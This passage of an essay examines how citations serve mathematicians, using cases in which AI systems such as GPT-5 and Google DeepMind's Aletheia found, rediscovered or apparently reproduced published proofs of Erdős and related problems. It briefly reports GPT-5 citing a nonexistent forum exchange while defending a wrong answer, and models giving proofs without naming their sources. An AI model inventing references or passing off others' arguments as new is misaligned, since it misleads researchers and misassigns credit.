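This is limited evidence that citations help mathematicians find results. Sawhney and Sellke say mathematicians have spent "a non-trivial amount of futile effort" on problems that others had already solved. They don't estimate how much, and Sawhney's own loss was small. The effort isn't always futile, since proving a known theorem for oneself can be good training, as it presumably is for the set theory students Geist and colleagues mention. But those students know a proof exists and can uncover it when they get stuck. Someone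 who believes a problem is open might spend months on it, or give up on a later result that could have used the theorem.

A defender of the strong credit thesis could say that such a person loses credit, because somebody else already has priority. That is part of the loss, and for a graduate student it may be the most painful part. But a mathematician who doesn't care about credit and only wants to know whether the conjecture is true would also benefit from a reference to Szemerédi's paper, and the strong thesis can't explain that benefit.

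### Whether finding results still needs citations

The episode could also support the opposite conclusion, that mathematicians no longer need citations to find things. GPT-5 found the paper by Lewis and colleagues although the paper doesn't mention Erdős. The conclusion is partly true, because an author who forgets to cite the source of a problem now does less harm to later searchers, who can use tools like GPT-5.

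However, the searches don't show that GPT-5 could find solutions without citations. It started from the problem's page on Bloom's site, which usually has some references. It then searched the internet, which has many surveys, reviews and reference lists, including the survey that connects problem 515 with its solution. Sawhney and Sellke say that GPT-5 found that survey only later, but they don't say whether the survey's text was in the model's training data. To test properly whether GPT-5 needs citations, somebody would have to remove them from the literature and repeat the searches.

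We also don't know how many published solutions GPT-5 failed to find among the problems that stayed open. It may be best at finding results that other mathematicians have discussed and cited, in which case the solutions it missed would be the least discussed and cited.

Erdős problems are also unusually easy to search for by content. Bloom writes on Erdős Problems that he usually includes a problem only if it is reasonably understandable and interesting on its own. He contrasts this with a long technical lemma that ends with the question "can this be improved?". Most results that mathematicians need while writing a proof are more like that lemma. They depend on definitions and notation from earlier pages, so there may be no short statement to search for. When Lyu and colleagues tested models on gaps in published proofs, the models rarely found a suitable theorem.

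A simpler reason to doubt that searching by content replaces citation is that people still need references to check and share what a search finds. GPT-5 gave Sawhney and Sellke references, so they could open the papers and check the proofs, and Bloom could add the references to his site. Prime Reboot's *Problem #339*, a copy of his page from January 2026, names the paper by Hegyvári and colleagues as the solution, so a reader no longer needs a language model or a list of 700 titles to find it. If Bloom deleted that reference and called the problem open again, the proof would still be correct and its authors would still have their names on a published paper, but the next person to choose problem 339 would have to find out again that somebody solved it in 2003.

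## Telling new results from rediscovered and copied ones

GPT-5's answers in October 2025 came with references, so a careful reader could see where the proofs came from. This is much harder when a language model writes out a proof and cites nothing. Suppose somebody asks a model to prove the theorem about tame graphs, and it returns a correct proof by induction on $n$. The proof could be

- a new result, if Petrov's paper doesn't exist and nobody else has proved the theorem,
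- a retrieved result, if the model found Petrov's paper and gives it as the source,
- an independent rediscovery, if Petrov proved the theorem but the model didn't draw on his paper or on anything derived from it, or
- an unattributed reproduction, if the model drew on Petrov's argument without naming him, whether or not anyone meant to hide the source.

Only the retrieved proof has to read differently, because it names Petrov; the other three could be identical. We need to know what other people have proved to judge whether the proof is new, and how the model arrived at it to tell a rediscovery from a reproduction. The proof itself doesn't contain this information. If it shared Petrov's odd notation or one of his misprints, we would suspect copying, but a short theorem may have only one or two natural proofs, and people who find them separately will write much the same thing.

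With Erdős problem 333, the difference came down to one line. The problem concerns a set $A$ of whole numbers that is sparse, in the sense that its share of the numbers up to $N$ tends to zero. Is there always a set $B$ such that every member of $A$ is a sum of two members of $B$, although the number of members of $B$ up to $N$ is a vanishing fraction of $\sqrt N$? The answer is no, and it follows from a theorem that Erdős himself published with D. J. Newman in 1977. For almost every choice of $n$ numbers up to $N$, they showed, $B$ needs at least

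$$\min\left(\frac{n}{\log N},\ \frac{\sqrt N}{2}\right)$$

members. If $n$ is about $N^{0.6}$ and $N$ is large, the minimum is $\sqrt N/2$, which is too many, yet $N^{0.6}$ numbers are still a tiny share of $N$.

Aletheia, a research agent at Google DeepMind, repeated Erdős and Newman's argument when it worked on this problem and cited their paper only in the last line of its answer. Without that line, the answer would have reproduced their argument without attribution.

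According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-written solution to problem 333 early on Christmas morning 2025. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved, entirely by itself, an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out the 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now "fallen for this twice", and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

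### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), is the most systematic attempt to sort such cases. They ran Aletheia, which uses Google's Gemini model, on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. A language model first filtered the answers, and human experts then judged whether the remaining ones were correct and new.

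This process produced 200 candidate answers that people could grade. Of these, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Feng and colleagues reported that five of the 13 appeared to be new. Two of those five settled a whole problem, and three settled part of one. The other eight were already in the literature. Aletheia had identified published solutions for five of them. It had given its own proofs for the other three, and human experts later found earlier ones.

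The third version, dated 5 February 2026, moves problem 935 from the new results to the rediscoveries. Its abstract still gives five new results and eight known ones, and a note on the changes describes the total as "down to 5". However, removing one from the first version's five leaves four. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, also counts four, and Quanta Magazine gives four new solutions and nine old ones. So one of the five results lost its claim to be new within a week of publication. (This shouldn't have surprised anyone, since the first version already described the proof as well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise.)

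Feng and colleagues found that checking the literature was the hardest step, harder than checking whether the proofs were correct. Formal verification couldn't help with it. Lean can confirm every step of a proof for problem 333, but that wouldn't show that Erdős and Newman had already solved the problem in 1977.

Problem 1089 shows how much can depend on a single remark. Let $g_d(n)$ be the smallest number of points in $d$-dimensional space that guarantees at least $n$ different distances between them. Erdős asked whether $g_d(n)/d^{\,n-1}$ approaches a limit as $d$ grows. It does, and the limit is $1/(n-1)!$ for $n \geq 2$.

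For example, when $n = 3$, we need the largest set of points with only two distances between them. The lists of $d+1$ zeros and ones with exactly two ones are points in a $d$-dimensional space. Two of them are $\sqrt2$ apart if they have a one in the same position and 2 apart if they don't. For $d = 3$ they are the six corners of an octahedron. There are $\binom{d+1}{2}$ of these points in general, and by a published theorem of Bannai, Bannai and Stanton, no set with only two distances has more than $\binom{d+2}{2}$ points. Both numbers are close to $d^2/2$ when $d$ is large, so the limit is $1/2$.

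Aletheia gave this argument and cited the theorem for the upper bound. The human experts eventually found that Bannai and Bannai had already answered the question in a remark in an earlier paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia never opened that paper in its recorded reasoning, so its answer met the study's definition of an independent rediscovery. But it mentioned the sequel many times in that reasoning, and the two papers have nearly the same authors and title. Feng and colleagues therefore thought the answer was very likely "subconscious" plagiarism.

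They use this term to mean that a model may repeat an argument from a text it was trained on, although its recorded reasoning doesn't show it consulting that text. The term comes from the human case of someone remembering an idea but not where they read it. Applied to a model, it should suggest only that training can leave an argument in the model without a reliable link to its source, not that the model has an unconscious mind. The logs record what Aletheia wrote and looked up while working, so they can rule out that it took a proof from the web during that work, but not that it learned the proof in training. For problem 659, Feng and colleagues searched the logs and confirmed that Aletheia had not opened a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer that contains essentially the same construction. They couldn't tell whether the model had met the post in training.

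This is why the study has no separate category for unattributed reproduction. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some of its "independent rediscoveries" may be unattributed reproductions.

### What a failed search shows

Before calling a result new, someone has to search for an earlier proof and fail to find one. When a language model does the search, Sawhney and Sellke call the outcome a "soft certificate".

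A rough calculation shows how much such a certificate is worth. In eight of the 13 cases in Google DeepMind's study, Aletheia gave a proof of its own rather than pointing to a published solution, and four of the eight turned out to have been essentially done before. So suppose that a problem a model has just solved has an even chance of a solution somewhere in print, and that a search finds such a solution 80% of the time when there is one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a solution exists is still

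$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} = \frac16 \approx 17\%.$$

A second failed search would reduce this to about 4% only if it were independent of the first, and two searches with the same model are likely to miss the same things. The 80% is invented, and the real figure must depend heavily on where the solution is. Besides Sheffer's blog post and the remark by Bannai and Bannai, the earlier solutions in Google DeepMind's study include a doctoral thesis and a theorem about infinite sets that one of its two discoverers never published.

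The solution to problem 397 was in a place where few researchers would look. The problem concerns the central binomial coefficients $\binom{2m}{m}$, and asks whether only finitely many products of different ones are equal to each other. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products. The smallest member is

$$\binom{6}{3}\binom{8}{4}\binom{100}{50} = \binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{6}\binom{98}{49}.$$

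We can check it without computing the large numbers. The last factor on the left is $198/50 = 3.96$ times the last factor on the right. The other factors multiply to 1,400 on the left and 5,544 on the right, and $5{,}544/1{,}400$ is also 3.96. GPT-5.2 Pro, combined with another AI system, Aristotle, later found a solution too. The question then turned out to be essentially one from a test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Somebody on a forum for competition problems had complained that it was "too easy". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies it as the third problem on the first day of the 2012 test.

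Human mathematicians also miss earlier solutions, even when they are careful about correctness. In 2025, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon disproved the conjecture in problem 707 and confirmed the result with a formal proof in Lean. They learned that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős made the conjecture, so a search limited to papers citing the conjecture would have missed Hall's paper.

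The difficulty extends beyond one website. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a collection of research problems for testing AI systems. It removed a problem taken from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of questions in group theory, after a second review found that the answer was already in the literature.

A failed search for an earlier solution is stronger evidence that none exists when the problem is famous, because dozens of specialists would probably know of one. It is weakest for the obscure problems that AI systems have most often solved. Scientific American reported that, according to the wiki Tao started, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October 2025, and that most of this help was literature search. Quanta Magazine says that 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of those changes also came from rediscovered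 or verified old proofs, so people were already correcting the site's records before language models were involved.

Outside Bloom's site, few people may be checking. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) collected 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv between March and August 2026, and found 1,712 whose authors disclosed that AI had contributed to the mathematics itself. These papers discuss named open problems 717 times, and in 510 cases the authors describe the problem as fully resolved. Jin and colleagues used a language model to extract these descriptions, and they warn that nobody independently verified the claims. We can't apply the failure rate from Google DeepMind's study to these claims, because many of the authors are presumably experts who had searched the literature first. But a team of specialists took weeks to lose confidence in one result out of five, so checking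 several hundred claims from six months would be a lot of work.

### Degrees of novelty

A new result can contain very little that is new. Problem 728 concerns whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ for which $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. For example, when $a = 7$, $b = 5$ and $n = 10$, $10!\,2! = 7{,}257{,}600$ is 12 times $7!\,5! = 604{,}800$. The question is how far $a + b$ can exceed $n$ when neither $a$ nor $b$ is too close to $n$. In January 2026, Barreto and his friend Liam Price obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro that the excess can be as large as any fixed multiple of $\log n$, for infinitely many $n$. Barreto had Aristotle check it in Lean.

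Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains the argument in ordinary mathematics. It takes $n = 2m$, $b = m$ and $a = m + k$, and the task becomes to find $m$ such that

$$\binom{m+k}{k} \ \text{ divides } \ \binom{2m}{m}, \qquad k \approx \log m.$$

By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when we add $m$ to itself in base $p$. In binary, 5 is 101, and $101 + 101 = 1010$ involves two carries, so $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ is divisible by 4 but not by 8. The proof counts the values of $m$ from $M$ to $2M$ that have too few carries for some small prime, or for which one of $m+1, \ldots, m+k$ is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. When $M$ is large, these bad values don't fill the whole range, so a suitable $m$ exists.

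A forum participant searched the literature for an earlier solution, and Tao found some more related papers, but nobody found the result itself. However, Carl Pomerance had already shown that for any fixed $k$, the single number $m + k$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ for almost every $m$. He used Kummer's theorem and the idea that the digits of $m$ behave as if they were random. Sothanaphan says that the AI proof is similar, but lets $k$ grow with $m$ and replaces $m + k$ with a more complicated divisor. After an early version of the write-up appeared, Pomerance extended his earlier work and reached similar results.

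Tao described the AI solution to problem 728 as a milestone, but with several qualifications. AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. Before that, the website's users had to work out what Erdős meant. The result was new as far as anyone knew, although people had proved similar results by similar methods.

Problem 652 was even closer to published work. It concerns $n$ points in the plane, ranked from fewest to most by how many different distances each has to the others. Erdős asked whether the $k$th point must have at least $\alpha_k\sqrt n$ distances, with $\alpha_k$ growing without limit as $k$ increases. Aletheia drew circles around each of the first $k$ points, one for each distance from that point, so every other point lies on $k$ of these circles. A known theorem by Pach and Sharir limits how often $n$ points can lie on a given number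 of circles, and comparing that limit with the number of times the points do lie on them gives $\alpha_k \geq c\,k^{1/4}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

Feng and colleagues list this result as new, but they also say it reduces immediately to the literature. Aletheia had credited the key theorem to a 1992 paper, but they couldn't find it there. They found a similar theorem, with different exponents, in a 1998 paper, and the argument worked after they corrected it.

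Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore treat the influence of earlier work as a spectrum. At one end, a model repeats a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it combines known techniques in a way that amounts to legitimate research. To avoid outright repetition, their test uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. Since no solution was known then, a model trained earlier can't have memorised one. Judging a problem to be open still relies on what Bloom and other specialists know, as every claim of novelty does, but most of these problems have received a great deal of attention for decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely.

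With a fixed budget of \$300 for each conjecture, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved two. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised its total to five. It solved several of these more than once. After a quick look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that its six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, as did its four proofs of problem 126, while its two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. A model reproducing one memorised proof would probably give the same argument each time, so the variety is some evidence against copying. The repetition on problem 1 is not good evidence of copying, because there may be only one natural way to disprove the conjecture.

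None of this shows how original the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom say experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work. When Epoch AI announced the results in September 2026, mathematicians had not yet digested the five solutions.

### Alon's proof without Alon's name

The best-documented case of possible copying is in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years about a question on error-correcting codes, and they asked GPT-5.

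We can state the question in terms of graphs. Take $n$ points and draw $r$ graphs on them. For any group of two or more points, count the edges of each graph that lie inside the group. How many graphs do we need so that every group has at least one odd count?

One graph is enough for three points, because a graph with all three edges has one edge inside each pair and three inside the whole group. One graph is not enough for four points. Each pair must contain an odd number of edges, so the graph must have all six possible edges, but then the whole group contains six, which is even.

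A simple argument shows that $n$ graphs are always enough. If we choose $r$ graphs at random, each one has an even count in a given group half the time, so all $r$ counts are even with probability $2^{-r}$. There are fewer than $2^n$ groups, so with $r = n$ some choice of graphs works for all of them. GPT-5 found this argument immediately, then argued to Guruswami and Gopalan that $n$ was essentially the right answer. At one point it cited a nonexistent exchange on an online forum in which one of them had asked the question and received the answer $n$.

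When challenged on one of its arguments, GPT-5 produced a correct four-step proof that at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ graphs ($n/2$ rounded down) are necessary.

1. Describe a group by numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, with $x_i = 1$ if point $i$ belongs to it and $x_i = 0$ if not. The number of edges of a graph inside the group is then the sum of $x_a x_b$ over all its edges $ab$, which is a polynomial of degree 2.
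2. Look for a group in which all $r$ of these polynomials are even. Also require $x_1 + \cdots + x_n$ to be even, so that the group can't consist of a single point. The degrees of these $r + 1$ polynomials add up to $2r + 1$.
3. The Chevalley–Warning theorem says that if the degrees add up to less than the number of variables, then the number of solutions is even. When $n$ is even and $r < n/2$, we have $2r + 1 < n$, so the theorem applies.
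4. The empty group is one solution. Since the number of solutions is even, there must be another, and it has at least two points. All its counts are even, so $r$ graphs are not enough. If $n$ is odd, leave out one point and apply the argument to the rest.

Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction, without GPT-5's help, that needs only $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ graphs. This gave them an exact answer, and they were excited that an AI had supplied half of it. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer on arXiv nearly three years earlier. His construction was different from theirs, but his proof that fewer graphs are not enough was exactly the one GPT-5 had given them.

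After learning about Alon's paper, they asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh conversation whether it knew anything about the question. It gave the correct answer, sketched the proof, and referred them to Theorem 1.6 of Alon's *Graph-Codes*. Asking separately for a source might therefore have revealed the paper before they got their hopes up.

Guruswami and Gopalan clearly rediscovered their half of the work independently. They conclude that GPT-5 apparently reproduced Alon's proof without recognising its source. This is probably right, since the arguments match and the paper was old enough to be in the training data. But other facts would also fit GPT-5 rediscovering the proof itself. It started by defending the wrong answer, which would be odd if it had learned the right one from Alon. One of its failed arguments already used quadratic polynomials, and on other attempts it set the problem up correctly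 but proved only weaker results. The Chevalley–Warning theorem is a natural tool to try once the counts are written as quadratic polynomials. The later conversation shows that GPT-5 Pro could find the paper, perhaps by searching the web, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 had used the paper earlier.

### Tracing a proof to training data

In principle, OpenAI could, for example, search GPT-5's training data for passages that resemble the proof. If Alon's paper and everything that repeats its argument were missing, GPT-5 couldn't have learned the proof in training. But if the paper were there, we wouldn't learn much, because a model trains on a vast number of arguments that it never reproduces. A search for similar wording could also miss the same argument in different notation.

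Another approach is to estimate how likely the model would have been to produce the proof if it had trained without a particular document. This is much closer to what we want to know, but nobody can retrain a large model for every suspicious proof, so the estimate has to rely on approximations. Even an accurate estimate might leave the result unclear, because GPT-5's proof may draw partly on Alon's paper, partly on later papers that discuss it, and partly on textbooks that apply the Chevalley–Warning theorem to similar problems. We would still have to decide how much of the proof must depend on Alon's paper before we call it a reproduction. Outsiders usually can't attempt either approach, since they don't have the training data.

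Jiang and colleagues recommend that anyone assessing AI research in mathematics look at the whole process, including the tools, intermediate outputs and human interventions, instead of the final proof alone. Records of that process can show that a model opened a paper while it was working. They are less useful for tracing what it learned beforehand, and sometimes they don't even settle whether it used a paper during the work. For problem 75, a model at Google DeepMind proved a stronger statement than the one on Bloom's site, and Feng and colleagues later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper. Even with the model's logs, they had difficulty telling whether it had rediscovered the argument or plagiarized it.

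Dates can provide better evidence. In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck tested GPT-5 on a recent paper on gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper is about how long the steps can be if no step may bring more improvement than the one before. Its first version proved that any length up to $1/L$ is safe, where $L$ measures how sharply the function can curve. The second version raised this to $1.75/L$, which is the best possible. Bubeck gave GPT-5 only the first version and asked it to improve the result. It proved that lengths up to $1.5/L$ are safe.

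According to Bubeck, the paper was too recent to be in the training data. He also checked that GPT-5 had not searched the web and found that its proof was quite different from the one in the second version, so the result is hard to explain as copying. The test was possible only because the paper was newer than the model, and Bubeck works for OpenAI, but the evidence is much stronger than any we have for Alon's proof.

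We could try something similar with Alon's theorem by giving the question to a model whose training ended before his paper appeared. If it found the same proof, we would know that a model can reach it without the paper. We still wouldn't know that GPT-5 had done so, and we would learn little from a failure, since older models are weaker.

### Why novelty matters apart from credit

Whether a result was retrieved or independently rediscovered doesn't change who gets credit, because somebody else was first in both cases. Feng and colleagues agree that all the credit belongs to the original authors either way, but they still distinguish them because a rediscovery has stronger implications for what Aletheia can do.

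Finding the 1977 paper on problem 333 shows that a system can search well and recognise an answer. Working out a proof without having seen one shows that it might solve a problem nobody has solved. Reproducing a memorised proof shows neither, although fitting it to a new question may take considerable mathematical ability. If we mistake reproductions for new results, we will expect too much of the system on problems that are still unsolved.

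Whether a result is new also affects how hard we judge the problem to be. A problem listed as open for decades may not be hard, though it is natural to assume so because good mathematicians have presumably tried it. Problem 397 appeared in Erdős and Graham's 1980 book, and Bloom's site listed it as open 45 years later, even though it had been used as a test question for teenagers in the meantime. Feng and colleagues suggest that their problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

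A real first solution can be misleading in the same way if hardly anyone had tried the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were forgotten until the website made them popular, and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. They single out three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture. Those problems were famous and already had many papers about them. The number of failed attempts on a problem is better evidence of its difficulty than the number of years it has been open.

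A defender of the strong credit thesis can accept all this and reply that how hard a problem was and what an AI system can do are interesting questions, but separate from whether a theorem is true. Yet the difference between a rediscovery and a reproduction can affect checking too. If GPT-5 worked out its proof separately from Alon, their agreement makes a mistake in the argument a little less likely, just as a second expert's reading would. If GPT-5 copied the proof, it would probably have copied any mistake too, so the agreement isn't evidence that the proof is correct. The same caution applies when two AI systems agree, because they may have learned from the same page.

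Whether two people or systems found a proof separately hardly matters when the proof is as short as Alon's, since anyone who knows the Chevalley–Warning theorem can check it in a few minutes. It matters more for a long proof that few people will read in full, because a reader might reasonably trust the proof more if it was found twice.

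## Whether mathematics could keep the references and drop the names

If names only assign credit, mathematics could delete every name from its literature and lose nothing but credit. As a thought experiment, we can work out what would happen if mathematicians did this, if they instead kept the names and deleted the references that locate results, or if machines took over finding or checking those results.

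### Numbers instead of names

If every paper had a permanent number and no named author, the proof about tame graphs would cite "Theorem 4.2 of paper 31,877". A reader could open that paper and check the theorem as easily as before, and the only obvious loss would be credit.

Something close to this has happened. In 2011, fans of an anime series were arguing on the website 4chan about the best order for its 14 episodes. One of them asked for the shortest list of episodes that contains every possible order as an unbroken run. With three episodes the answer is nine, because the list 123121321 contains all six orders and no shorter list does. An anonymous user soon posted a proof that for $n$ episodes the list must have at least

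$$n! + (n-1)! + (n-2)! + n - 3$$

entries, which is 9 for $n = 3$ and 93,884,313,611 for $n = 14$. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sci-Fi Writer Greg Egan and Anonymous Math Whiz Advance Permutation Problem* (2018), apparently only one professional mathematician noticed the proof at the time, and he didn't check it carefully.

Scientific American's *How Anime Fans Stumbled upon a Mathematical Proof* describes how the proof resurfaced. A mathematician named Johnston found a copy on a fan site through a web search and cited it on his blog without working through the maths. Several years later, Robin Houston came across the blog post while reading about a new upper bound by the novelist Greg Egan. Houston and Jay Pantone each verified the proof and wrote it up with Vince Vatter. Their paper, *A lower bound on the length of the shortest superpattern* (Anonymous 4chan Poster, Houston and colleagues,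 2018), gives the web addresses of the original discussion and the copy. Readers could find the proof through a link and check its steps without knowing the author's name.

It wasn't easy, though. Pantone said that checking the proof took a lot of work because the key ideas weren't clearly expressed, and he couldn't ask the author what they meant. (We can't blame the seven-year delay on the missing name alone, since few mathematicians look for theorems on 4chan.)

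Deleting names would also hide whether two papers came from different people, so readers couldn't tell whether two proofs of Okafor's bound were independent. They would lose the author's track record too, which matters when they haven't checked the proof.

We could restore all this by giving each author a number. Readers would know that author 5,112 proved the bound and forty other theorems, one of which turned out to be false. But a number that an author keeps from paper to paper is in effect a name, and a hiring committee could use it as one. So a public record of who is reliable is also a record of who deserves credit. The only way I can see to separate the two is to have a trusted registrar keep the identities secret and publish only error rates.

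### Names without numbers

Suppose mathematicians wrote only "by a theorem of Okafor". If Okafor had published 60 papers with eight theorems each, a reader would have 480 theorems to look through, which would take 16 hours at two minutes each. The reader could email Okafor, if still alive and willing to answer, to ask which theorem was meant. Thurston's geometers often relied on asking people.

False claims would be much harder to expose if mathematicians cited names without references. People catch invented references because they are specific enough to check. If a proof cites Theorem 4.2 of a particular paper, a reader can discover within minutes that the paper has no such theorem. If the proof credited a bound only to Okafor, who has written 60 papers, a reader would have to read all of them, and perhaps some letters and lecture notes too, to show that Okafor never proved it.

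A bare name would still help readers somewhat in finding a result. Someone who reads "Petrov had already proved this" knows to stop looking for a first proof and look for Petrov's instead. A name would also preserve most of the credit, but not all of it, because many mathematicians share a surname and readers couldn't tell whether Petrov was first without the date "1979". Credit therefore needs some of the same information that readers use to locate the paper.

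### A perfect search tool

GPT-5 found several forgotten solutions to Erdős problems from the statements of the problems. Suppose a tool could do this without fail, returning every published proof of any statement entered. The reader of the proof about tame graphs could enter the bound and get Okafor's paper, and the proof's author could enter the main theorem and get Petrov's.

This tool would make many citations unnecessary both for finding results and for assigning credit, because it would show who published a theorem first, whether or not later authors had cited them. So even if citations only assign credit, the tool would still reduce the need for them.

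It would not replace the citation of Marchetti, because the deletion method isn't a theorem and has no statement to enter. It also would not show which sources an author had used. If it returned three proofs of the bound, any correct one would support the step, but the results would not help a reader tell whether a later proof was independent of Okafor's.

The description of the tool also leaves open what counts as the same result. The European Mathematical Society's *Comments on the EMS Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2017) says that people often dispute whether two results or proofs are the same, and that the society's ethics committee normally asks experts. For Erdős problem 750, the partial result followed from the published theorem only after a further step, and a tool that returned only exact matches would miss such a theorem. To return everything from which a statement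 follows, the tool would have to prove theorems itself.

Checking would still be necessary. The tool returns published proofs, and some published proofs are wrong.

### A perfect checker

Suppose instead that a machine checked every proof, including the proofs of all the results that proof relied on. Nobody would have to trust Okafor or a referee, and each dependency would have a label, as in Lean. A name would add no evidence that the proof was correct. Credit would be unaffected, and most of the difficulty of finding results would remain.

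The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* points to a gap that would remain in translating between a computer's version of a concept and the human one. Suppose the person who typed in the definition of "tame" made a mistake, and no graph with four or more vertices satisfies it. The machine would accept the theorem about tame graphs, because a claim about every member of an empty collection is automatically true. It would accept the opposite claim for the same reason. To discover the mistake, a reader would have to compare the formal definition with the intended one, and it would help to know whom to ask. Names would therefore keep some use, but for definitions and statements rather than proofs.

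A complete check also doesn't explain anything, so a reader who wanted to understand why tame graphs have so few edges might still want Okafor's paper after the machine had confirmed that they do.

### Somebody to answer for mistakes

The thought experiments treat credit as separate from the record of results. But perhaps the record is good partly because people get credit for contributing to it.

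One reason to think so is that the person who takes the credit also takes responsibility. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Authorship*, a general guide for researchers, states that science depends partly on being able to identify who is responsible for a piece of work. In mathematics, the author usually knows where the difficult steps are, and has a reputation to lose if those steps are wrong. After Voevodsky found the mistake in his lemma, he also worked out what could replace it.

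However, the person who answers readers' questions needn't have a claim to the prize. An institute could employ people to maintain old papers and reply to queries about them, and it could continue after an author like Okafor retires or dies. Credit can also make authors worse at admitting errors. Voevodsky stood by his 1990 theorem with Kapranov for fifteen years after Simpson's paper. He seems to have been sincerely convinced, but an author who only wanted to protect a reputation would have done the same.

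### Reputation as evidence

A reputation can be useful when nobody has checked a proof. In *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) report experiments in which students and research mathematicians rated how persuasive arguments were. In some situations both groups were more persuaded when the argument came with an expert's name. The researchers' explanation is that the name matters only when the reader is already unsure about the argument.

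That would be a sensible way to behave. Suppose 95% of one author's claimed theorems are correct, and 80% of another's. A careful reader spots an error 70% of the time and never objects to a correct proof. If one such reader approves a theorem by each author, the chances that the theorems are correct become

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.3} \approx 0.984 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.3} \approx 0.930.$$

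After a second, independent reader approves them, the chances are about 0.995 and 0.978, and the difference between the authors shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than two.

With the same numbers, a theorem by the less reliable author that two people have checked is more likely to be correct (0.978) than an unread theorem by the more reliable author (0.95). But when people rely on reputation instead of reading, everybody may trust the unread one, as Voevodsky found with his own paper.

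An author's name can also affect how mathematicians check a proof. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews with nine mathematicians about six arguments, supposedly by other mathematicians or by undergraduates. The mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. The sample is small, but the result fits the view of Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a claim on authority, and sometimes remain unsure after reading a proof. If a referee approves a paper partly because of the author's name, a reader who trusts both the author and the referee counts the same evidence twice. This is a good reason for the rule in the European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) that referees should ignore an author's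 status.

### Rewards for being first

If only the first person to publish a result gets the credit, anyone who delays publishing risks losing it. Darwin rushed to publish *On the Origin of Species* after learning that a colleague had a nearly identical theory (Kellogg Insight, 2025). Other people can find and check a published result, so rewarding priority seems to benefit them too.

Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, credits this argument to Dasgupta and David and discusses an objection by the philosopher Michael Strevens. Scientists who want to be first have a reason to publish a finished discovery, but until then they have a reason to hide their partial results, because a rival could use them. Heesen replies that scientists can also claim credit for partial results, and uses a mathematical model to show that this often makes sharing worthwhile.

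In a simplified version, two equally fast mathematicians, Vega and a rival, are working on a theorem that requires a lemma. Whoever publishes the lemma first earns credit $a$, and whoever publishes the theorem first earns $b$. As in Heesen's model, the time each part takes is random, and past effort doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to take, so whenever both are working, each has an even chance of finishing first.

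Vega has just proved the lemma. If Vega publishes it, both race for the theorem, so Vega's expected credit is $a + b/2$. If Vega keeps it secret, there is an even chance of proving the theorem before the rival proves the lemma, which would earn $a + b$. Otherwise the rival publishes the lemma, and they race for the theorem. Vega's expected credit is then

$$\frac{a+b}{2} + \frac12 \cdot \frac{b}{2} = \frac{a}{2} + \frac{3b}{4}.$$

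Publishing is better if the lemma earns more than half as much credit as the theorem ($a > b/2$). With $a = b = 1$, Vega expects 1.5 from publishing and 1.25 from secrecy. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1.8$, Vega expects 1.1 from publishing and 1.45 from secrecy, so secrecy is better. Heesen's own model allows any number of competitors and stages. Its main result relies on an assumption called "proportional credit", and the example shows why some such assumption is needed.

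This gives names an indirect role in finding results. A lemma earns credit mostly because the people who use it say whose it is. If they stopped, $a$ would fall towards zero and Vega would do better to hide the lemma. A defender of the credit thesis can set aside what makes people prove theorems, but not so easily what makes people disclose them, because nobody can find a lemma that Vega keeps hidden. How strong the effect is in mathematics is a separate question. Thurston complained that mathematicians give credit for theorems and undervalue everything else, which suggests that $a$ is often small already.

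In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) also defends priority, mainly as a way to divide resources among competing research programmes rather than to encourage prompt publication. He argues that rewarding only the first success divides them efficiently when later successes add little. I doubt that mathematics meets this condition as well as some sciences do, because a second proof like Petrov's is a safeguard in case the first fails. The European Mathematical Society's ethics committee also considers variant proofs of existing results valuable.

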